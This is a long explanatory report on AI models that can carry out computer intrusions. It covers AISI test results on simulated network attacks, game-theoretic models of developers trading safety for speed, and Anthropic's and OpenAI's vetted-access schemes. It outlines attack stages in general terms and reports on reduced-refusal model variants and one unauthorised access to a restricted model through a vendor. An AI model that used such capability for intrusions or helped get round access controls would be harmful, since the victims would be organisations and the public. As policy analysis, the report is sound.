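# The race for AI models that can hack: developers, states and criminals

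## What a cyber-capable model is and who is racing for one

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can carry out substantial parts of a computer intrusion, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. Most are general-purpose language models that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell for programming, research and office work. They have become better at breaking into computers as they have become better at writing software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked this progress since 2023. In 2024 the best models could barely complete a beginner's security exercise. By the spring of 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, one model could take over a small simulated company network from start to finish. Companies now compete to build such models.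 Governments want to use them and keep them from rivals, while hackers, from intelligence services to extortion gangs, look for ways to get access to them.

### The steps of an intrusion

An intruder usually starts by finding out which machines an organisation exposes to the internet, what software they run and who works there. The intruder may then get in through a flaw in a program, a stolen password or an employee who opens the wrong attachment. This first foothold is often an ordinary user's account with little of interest on it, so the intruder tries to gain administrator privileges by stealing more passwords or exploiting another flaw. With those privileges, the intruder moves from machine to machine (known as lateral movement) until they find something valuable, then copies the data out, or locks it and demands money. Each step depends on the one before, so an intruder who does most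 of them well but gets stuck halfway usually gets nothing.

Some of the most prized flaws are zero-days, which are unknown to the people who could fix them, so even a careful organisation has no patch to install. Finding them has long been slow work for scarce specialists. A model that finds them cheaply lets more groups afford them.

Models now perform most of this chain, at least in tests. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, could discover and exploit flaws on its own and carry out a multi-stage attack on a vulnerable network. Testers had told it to do so and had connected it to the network. Human professionals would need days for the same work. The evidence is weakest for breaking into a network, because AISI tests flaw-finding in separate exercises and gives the model a foothold at the start of its simulated network attacks.

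### Weights, access and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level, mostly keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model. The model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse requests, monitor use and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, so it can't cut off access for people who already have a copy.

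Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop harmful use. They work much better on a hosted model than on one whose weights are released, because anyone with the weights can retrain the refusals away and run the model without the filters. A developer that doesn't trust safeguards in either case can choose a restricted release, which gives only vetted users access, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners.

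A language model by itself only produces text. To attack or defend a system, it needs an agent framework, which is software that connects it to tools, feeds the results back and lets it continue through many steps. Its capability in practice therefore depends on the framework and on how much computing the user pays for, as well as on the weights. A well-funded attacker may be able to do more with the same model than a teenager with a subscription. Testers measure this computing in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expects that it would have improved further with a higher limit.

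### How AISI measures the capability

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. But each exercise tests one skill, whereas an intrusion requires dozens of steps in a row.

AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, for that purpose. The best known, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the stages: reconnaissance, exploitation, theft of credentials, lateral movement, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and establishing further access. The goal is to obtain sensitive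 data from a protected internal database. The testers group the 32 steps into nine milestones so that a model that stalls still gets a score. They used a fairly standard agent framework with security-testing tools.

Mythos Preview completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes "Cooling Tower" as a simulation of an industrial control system. The earlier checkpoint had never completed that range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

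With only ten attempts, a rise from three to six could be partly luck, though the completions of "Cooling Tower" also suggest improvement. If the gain is real, it came without a new product, so a rival or government that watches only for launches would have missed it.

AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. A task's length is the estimated time a human expert would need to complete it. For its suite of narrow exercises, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgement for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date gives a doubling time of d months. A horizon of H₀ then grows to H₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months.

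In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time, d, at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the earlier rate (a factor of about 2.8) and to about 94 minutes at the revised rate (a factor of about 5.9). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both came out well above even the faster curve.

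This suite is too easy to measure how far above the old trend the two models are. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth after the testers lifted their limit on tokens. When a model solves nearly every task, its success rate doesn't drop to 80% at any task length in the suite, so the length at which it would can't be estimated reliably. AISI left open whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend or are a one-off break from the old one.

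The 4.7-month figure is more robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and other groups' estimates are similar. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 using data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison, found 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The groups used different tasks and settings, so the agreement is rough, but all of them find that the horizon doubles within months and that the pace has picked up.

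### What an undefended network leaves out

The horizon figures probably understate what models can do, because AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep old and new models comparable. The cyber ranges overstate it, because the simulated networks have no staff watching the logs and no software blocking suspicious behaviour, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. A real intruder has to avoid detection, which takes time and rules out shortcuts. A model that gets through in 3 of 10 attempts by trying everything it can might lose its foothold on a guarded network within the first hour.

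AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone has gained access to the network, but that its tests can't settle whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Even this limited ability is a concern, because many organisations run weakly defended networks, and an attacker who can choose among thousands of them doesn't need to succeed more than three times in ten. AISI is now building ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. Until it reports results from those, its published completion rates are best read as a measure of how the models of spring 2026 perform on unmonitored networks.

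Governments also worry that AI could weaken encryption. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use, but that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. In a more urgent release that day, the NSA called the discoveries, alongside advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, though they still advise businesses to move quickly to newer algorithms.

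### Three contests

There are at least three races for AI models that can hack, each with different players and goals.

Developers compete with each other, mostly for customers. Each wants the model that programmers prefer. Finding and exploiting bugs takes much the same skill as writing code, so each developer gets a better hacking model largely whether or not it set out to build one. Security firms and government agencies are also buyers. Each developer wants to avoid losing the market to a rival or having its own model cause damage.

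States compete to read each other's secrets, protect their own, and have the leading AI companies on their soil. In their December announcement, the NSA and its partners described American leadership in AI as "essential to the security of our digital infrastructure", a claim about power as much as safety. Governments also want to deny the technology to their rivals, which is harder.

Attackers and defenders were competing long before AI. The attackers include criminals who want money and state hackers who want intelligence, and the defenders include hospitals, banks and the volunteers who maintain free software. Defenders have to close or watch every way in, because an attacker needs only one that works. Models help both sides, and AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. But attackers may benefit sooner. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security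 Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote that AI will improve defence "over time", but described its effect on the speed and scale of attacks in the present tense. An attacker can use a flaw on the day a model finds it, while a defender has to write a patch, test it and persuade thousands of organisations to install it.

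A move in one contest affects the others. If a developer launches a stronger programming model to win customers, its rivals have to respond. Attackers open accounts to test how much the safeguards let through, defenders use the model to search their own code for flaws, and a company abroad can start on distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. Distillation is a cheap way for that company to catch up in the market, but Washington treats it as a security matter. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that Chinese companies were doing it on an industrial scale.

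Releasing a model only to chosen defenders gives them a head start, but it reduces sales, leaves an opening for a less careful competitor and makes the weights more attractive to steal. A company that is behind may publish its weights to win users, and any attacker can then get a copy that nobody can withdraw. Open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills, but AISI measures the gap in months and has found that it is narrowing. Defenders' work can also affect spying, since an intelligence service may lose a way into its targets when they fix a flaw in a widely used program.

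In June 2026, CyberScoop reported that the Five Eyes agencies expected the kind of hacking capability that developers were then withholding to become broadly available within the year. The agencies cited no classified evidence, so this is a forecast by well-placed people whose reasoning outsiders cannot check.

### Where "arms race" fits

In an arms race, each side builds because the other is building, and both may spend more without becoming safer. Parts of the present situation look like this, since attackers and defenders adopt models partly because the other side has them, and governments justify haste by pointing to each other.

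The comparison with an arms race is misleading in a few ways, most of all because private companies build these models for a mass market, whereas states order missiles, which have few other uses. The models' hacking skill also comes with their programming skill. If that is right, a government can't use the usual means of arms control to stop progress in hacking while progress in programming continues. It can still influence who gets access, under which safeguards, and how well the developer protects the weights.

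The technology is also dual-use in a way that missiles are not. The same search that shows an attacker how to break in shows a defender what to fix, and because rival countries run much of the same software, a fix made in one protects people in the other. This makes some cooperation among competitors easy. After the NSA's warning, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a joint statement supporting stronger encryption, CBS News reported. Cooperation over the pace of development is harder, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

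## Why competing developers trade safety for speed

A developer under pressure to launch a cyber-capable model gets only part of the benefit of further testing, because most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Game theorists have tried to work out how cautious developers remain under this pressure. They describe a race with a few numbers, such as the size of the lead and the speed a developer gains by taking fewer precautions, and look for the equilibrium, where no developer can do better by changing only its own choices.

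Most of these games model a race for a much larger prize than a good hacking model: the first AI powerful enough to transform the economy or the balance between states. Competition over hacking models has no such end point, because a better one follows every few months. Much of the harm also comes from criminals and spies who obtain a model, rather than from the company that built it. Both differences affect how well the games' results apply to hacking models.

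### Lead and enmity

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In its game, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so any increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

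A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe win than its own. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. It then wins, with an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it stays behind instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s. Overtaking therefore pays when

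s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can afford to be as careful as Δ/e and no more, because any extra caution invites the second team to cut corners and pass it. Going below Δ/e would add risk and gain nothing. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e),

which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below 0.05, for a payoff of about 0.05. Staying behind is also worth 0.05, which is the 0.25 chance of avoiding disaster times the 0.2 the second team gets if the leader wins safely, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety of almost 0.3, and it would prefer that to the 0.1 it would get by staying behind.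 Both teams would be four times better off if both were completely safe, with the leader getting 1 instead of 0.25 and the second team 0.2 instead of 0.05. But they can't reach that outcome by acting separately, because the second team would then cut its safety to just under 0.8 and win.

Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises the leader's safety to 0.5. Adding teams usually lowers safety because it narrows the gap between the best two. If each of n teams has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, that gap averages μ/(n + 1). With μ = 1, the average is a third for two teams and a sixth for five.

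The result also depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for teams that know nothing about anyone's capability (including their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.8:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 3 | 5 teams, μ = 3 |
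|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Its own capability | 63% | 80% | 12% | 40% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

A higher μ means that winning depends more on capability and less on skimping on safety, so the risk falls in every row. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know their positions in the race. A team that knows it is neck and neck with another will gamble, but one that doesn't know its position must choose a single level of caution for every position it might be in.

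In the paper's abstract, this becomes a stronger, general rule that danger rises the more the teams know. But with μ = 1 the public case is slightly safer than the private one, and according to the body of the paper, this can happen when enmity and μ are low. When μ is high, public knowledge is clearly more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams rarely win. A leader that knows every team's capability takes risks whenever the second team is close, which happens much more often.

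This also explains the one case in which more teams reduce the risk. If teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that skimped on safety. At an enmity of 0.8, a race among five teams is safer than a race between two only when μ is above about 5.9, where the chance of disaster is already down to about 3%.

Developers of cyber-capable models are closest to the public case, because AISI publishes its test results and any developer can buy access to most of its rivals' products. In that case, the formula implies that a leader with a close follower will take little care. But nobody can measure leads or enmity on the formula's scales, so almost any behaviour fits some pair of values. Anthropic may have limited Mythos Preview to vetted partners because it had a comfortable lead, because it felt little enmity towards its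 rivals, or for a reason that the game leaves out.

The model's payoffs fit hacking less well. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster leaves every team with nothing, but AI companies would survive a wave of extortion attacks on hospitals. If developers instead keep a payoff of d after a disaster, because strangers bear most of the harm, the same reasoning gives a safety of Δ(1 − d)/e, again capped at 1, as long as developers don't prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.5 when developers lose everything in a disaster, and 0.25 when they lose half. The leader is therefore less careful than the original formula predicts when third parties bear much of the harm.

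The game also counts only the winner's safety, which makes sense if the race ends when somebody wins. But in cyber capability, a careful leader protects people only until the next developer reaches the same level, and an attacker will pick whichever capable model is easiest to misuse. The formula describes the pressure on one company at one launch. The danger to the public depends more on the least careful developer whose model is capable enough for an attack.

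### A race in many steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a series of rounds instead of a single choice of safety level. Two developers each need W steps to win a final prize B, and in each round along the way they share a smaller benefit b, which represents income from intermediate products. A safe developer pays a cost each round and advances one step. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and advances v steps, where v is greater than 1, but takes two risks. By the end of the race, a setback may wipe out its earnings, with probability p if it was always unsafe and half of p if it was unsafe half the time. Somebody may also discover its unsafe behaviour in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

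Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers that tend to imitate whichever strategy is earning more, rather than assuming that developers calculate perfectly. One strategy is always safe, another is always unsafe, and a conditional strategy starts safe and then copies the opponent's previous move.

When the final prize is close and far outweighs the income from each round, two simple comparisons settle the outcome. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they get there v times sooner and keep it with probability 1 − p. Counted per round, an unsafe pair earns v(1 − p) times as much as a safe pair, so developers as a group do better by being safe when

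p > 1 − 1/v.

An individual developer has a stronger reason to cut corners, because against a safe opponent it takes the whole prize. Count earnings in half-prizes and suppose that a developer is as likely to meet a safe opponent as an unsafe one. A safe developer gets one half-prize from a safe opponent and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets two from a safe opponent and one from an unsafe one, and all three count v(1 − p) times. Safe behaviour spreads only if 1 > 3v(1 − p), or

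p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk p are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, developers are unsafe and do better for it. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough to keep them safe without any rule. Between the thresholds, they would all earn more if everyone were safe, but imitation drives them to be unsafe. At p = 0.6, for instance, an unsafe pair earns 60% of what a safe pair would, yet the unsafe strategy still takes over in the simulations.

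The conditional strategy doesn't help in such a short race because it only starts copying its opponent after the first round, and by then an unsafe opponent has a lead it never loses. With more than two developers, the middle zone grows until no level of risk keeps everyone safe, since it becomes more likely that at least one developer cuts corners and wins.

But safe and conditional strategies do well when the final prize is so far off that the income from each round matters more. The result then depends on how likely somebody is to expose an unsafe developer, and speed hardly affects it. Han and colleagues also find conditions in which developers are more careful than is good for them, and they warn that regulation could make this worse.

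That warning doesn't transfer to hacking models, because the paper measures social welfare as the developers' average payoff. It also tests a version in which a setback hurts others, but those others are competitors in the same race. The measure leaves out outside victims, such as a hospital that loses its records to an intruder. If it included their losses, society would want caution at lower levels of p than the developers do. For the developers, p may be quite small, since the losses from misuse fall mostly on victims. The developers could then be in the zone where being unsafe benefits all of them.

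In other respects, this game fits AI development better than a single short race does, because every new model brings in subscriptions and contracts. If developers care mainly about that income, they are in the long race, where exposure restrains them, but if they believe a decisive prize is a few years away, they are in the short one.

Exposure is also more effective against some safety shortcuts than others. Outsiders can test a model's refusals and publish the requests that get through, but they can't easily see how well a company protects its model weights, and a victim may never learn which model an intruder used. Competing developers will therefore probably skimp most on precautions that outsiders can't check.

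### When a shared catastrophe drops out

One might hope that a large enough danger would restrain everybody. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if all the players would suffer the catastrophe alike. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. Two players each decide when to deploy it. Deployment costs I and yields a prize worth V if the system is safe, which it is with probability π. If it isn't, each player loses D. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower, who receives a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

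Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels, so the player deploys when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The size of the catastrophe has no effect on this trigger. Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 1, the system has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each player 10. Each player is ready to deploy once the prize is worth 2, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 12. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region". At a prize of 6, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower 5, whereas both would get 0 if nobody deployed. If a catastrophe cost each player 100 instead, the trigger would stay at 2 while the break-even point would rise to 102.

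This argument depends on what happens if a player waits. The follower's payoff includes the full expected loss from catastrophe, so Tan assumes that the rival will deploy when the waiting player would have, and no more safely. The comparison leaves out the case in which both wait.

To see how much this matters, let q be the probability that the rival deploys if one waits, and let the payoff be 0 if neither does. In a winner-takes-all race, waiting then has an expected cost of q(1 − π)D, and a player deploys when

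V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π.

If the rival is certain to go ahead (q = 1), the trigger is 2, as in Tan, however large the loss from a catastrophe. If there is any chance that the rival would wait, a larger loss raises the trigger and so deters the developer. With a one-in-five chance of waiting (q = 0.8), the trigger is 4 for a loss of 10 and 22 for a loss of 100.

The nuclear standoff that Tan uses as a comparison is the opposite extreme, q = 0. A country that doesn't strike first survives as long as the other side doesn't strike either, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. Tan answers that the AI race is already under way and that each side should expect the other to press on. That may be right, but it is a claim about what rivals will do, and it needs evidence beyond the algebra.

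In Tan's model, a system becomes safer the longer its developer works on safety, but Tan compares the two payoffs at a single moment. A rival that deployed six months later would have a safer system, and a developer that waited would share in that benefit.

The possible catastrophe also affects the decision again when a player believes that one side is more careful than the other. If a player puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5, then with the numbers above it should deploy however small the prize, to keep the less careful rival from going first. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as reasoning of this kind. A player that thinks its rival is more careful has more reason to wait. With the two probabilities swapped, its trigger doubles from 2 to 4.

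The assumption that everyone suffers alike is the weakest part of the argument when it is applied to hacking models. If criminals use one company's model in a damaging attack, that company faces lawsuits and regulators and loses customers, while its competitors may gain. These losses don't cancel out, because they fall on only one player. Tan reaches a similar conclusion when adding a liability that only the deploying player pays. The liability has to be 2D to align private decisions with the players' joint interest, because there are two victims. Tan concedes that no company could post a bond for twice the cost of global ruin. The losses from a hacking campaign, however, are finite, and insurers already price some of them.

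Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. An equal split removes the rush altogether, because a follower then gets as much as the leader without the cost of deployment. Customers in the AI market already divide their spending among several developers, so the pressure to rush is weaker than in the winner-takes-all case.

A familiar excuse carries over from this game, that if we don't release it, somebody else will. The excuse has some force when an equally capable open-weight model is a few weeks away. It is much weaker when that model is a year away, because defenders can use the time to fix their software. In Tan's game, a delay has no such value.

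### What people and language models do in a race

All these results depend on how players respond to incentives, which experimenters can observe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a two-person version of the repeated race. Their main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. Each player acted as a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Players saw each other's previous choice, earnings and position.

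Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average was nine rounds. The player in front at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or tied winner could suffer a setback, and that player then lost everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

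Players chose unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, although the experimenters had predicted, and registered in advance, that people would be more careful at 90%. A separate test of each player's taste for gambling didn't predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after seeing how the first players behaved, and players in that condition chose unsafe more often, 64% of the time.

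The rules may explain part of the missing effect. In a nine-round race against somebody who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one move carries only a 10% risk of a setback. Its expected value is about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe and sharing the prize. When the maximum is 60%, its expected value is about 103. Changing the maximum therefore makes little difference to a player deciding whether to make a first unsafe move, although it makes a large difference to one who is always unsafe.

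The opponent's previous move did predict unsafe choices. In the main regressions, the odds that a player would play unsafe were roughly twice as high after the opponent had done so. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than players copying their opponents. In the type of analysis the experimenters had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect is smaller and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

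The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead. But of the four main regressions that include the gap between players, only one shows a significant effect in that direction (p = 0.048), and that effect applies to rounds after both players had moved safely. The two simplest regressions show the opposite effect, though it isn't significant. Unsafe moves also help players get ahead, so many leaders had already been taking risks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from players' existing habits. The experimenters analyzed position and copying only after their registered predictions had failed, and they describe these analyses as exploratory.

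In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, and people 56%. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, as one would expect if falling behind matters. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 84% and 87%, so position made almost no difference. When the researchers instructed GPT-5-nano to act as an executive with a strong appetite for risk, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading than when behind.

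Language models may follow such a race poorly. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Instructions had a far greater effect than position. Among models given the full range of risk instructions, switching from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are a weak guide to how companies behave, and they are not an independent check on the human experiment because Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both.

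The human results also apply only imperfectly to cyber capability. Players risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer with weak safeguards puts strangers at risk. People who cut corners at their own risk would probably do so at least as readily at other people's, but the experiment didn't test that. It also gave players a button marked "unsafe", while a developer may not learn for months how much harm a release made possible.

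Copying a rival seems more relevant to developers than falling behind does. The evidence for copying is somewhat stronger, and developers can copy each other because each can see what the others have launched and on what terms.

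## Restricted release and the pressure to match rivals

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a cyber-capable model for vetted users only, and OpenAI did the same a week later. OpenAI's plans were probably well advanced when Anthropic made its announcement, although it seemed to be copying Anthropic. That day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* cited an unnamed source who said that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. By the autumn, both companies had much the same system, in which anyone can buy a model with strong safeguards and vetted users get a version that refuses less.

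### How Anthropic widened access

Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security firm CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They use Mythos Preview as a hosted model to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which users would pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. The company had no plans to sell Mythos Preview to the public, and wanted better safeguards before it sold any model of that class widely.

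On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They came from more than 15 countries, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered its existing Mythos users an upgrade to Mythos 5. By then more than 200 companies and governments had access to the restricted Mythos line, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests about hacking and biology and passes them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. The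 US government temporarily suspended access to Mythos 5 under export controls, then let Anthropic restore it to a set of US organisations.

In August Anthropic found a way to serve defenders it hadn't vetted individually. It reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the danger comes from letting a user instruct the model directly. So a business customer can have Mythos 5 scan code the business owns and return a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't ask the model for anything else. On 6 October Anthropic opened the Cyber Verification Program, a three-level application scheme, and moved the Glasswing members to its top level.

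### How OpenAI widened access

OpenAI started with an application scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that individuals could join by submitting a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona checked. On 14 April OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the scheme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer refusals and extra training for security work. The news agency AFP reported that OpenAI did not name any of these partners. At the end of April OpenAI opened the scheme to vetted government bodies at every level, from federal to local.

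OpenAI sold its next model, GPT-5.5, to the public in late April with standard safeguards. The restricted version followed on 7 May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explained that the company had trained this version mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much better at hacking than the public one. OpenAI was thus restricting access to a model that refused less, more than access to greater hacking skill, whereas Anthropic at that point was keeping its whole model from the public.

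In August OpenAI split its scheme, by then called Daybreak, into two levels, Blue and Red. Blue removes the filters around the public model but leaves its trained refusals in place. Red provides models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. The public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, carried out 95.0%.

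GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI to tighten access again. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to give its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and to Blue users later. According to Fortune (2026), the testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and OpenAI declined to name them.

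### Who vets whom

The table shows the levels that OpenAI set in August and those that Anthropic listed in early December.

| Level | Who can get it | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to intrusions |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations | Developing exploits and testing defences with permission |
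| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to intrusions |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Developing exploits and testing defences with permission |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids |

The companies do the vetting themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence Anthropic asks for. An individual needs a government photo ID. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show an accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a flaw. A company's own red team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, must confirm that somebody with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to answer within two days for Defense Access and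 two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

By default, Anthropic keeps users' data to look for misuse. It also bans extortion and physical damage at every level. Checks on applicants can establish who they are and what work they normally do. These checks are less useful against a dishonest employee at an honest firm or a thief who takes over an approved account, so both companies also require stronger login security.

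### The case for a short list and the case against

Anthropic argues for moving slowly so that defenders have time to fix important software before attackers get a comparable model. Giving a small group access can do a lot of good in that time, because a fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it, including people who never had access to the model.

A short list also gives attackers fewer ways in. If each approved user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an attacker use the model, the chance that at least one of 50 users does so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. With 3,000 users, it is about 95%. These numbers are only illustrative, and short lists can fail too. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* mentions a group that had already got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

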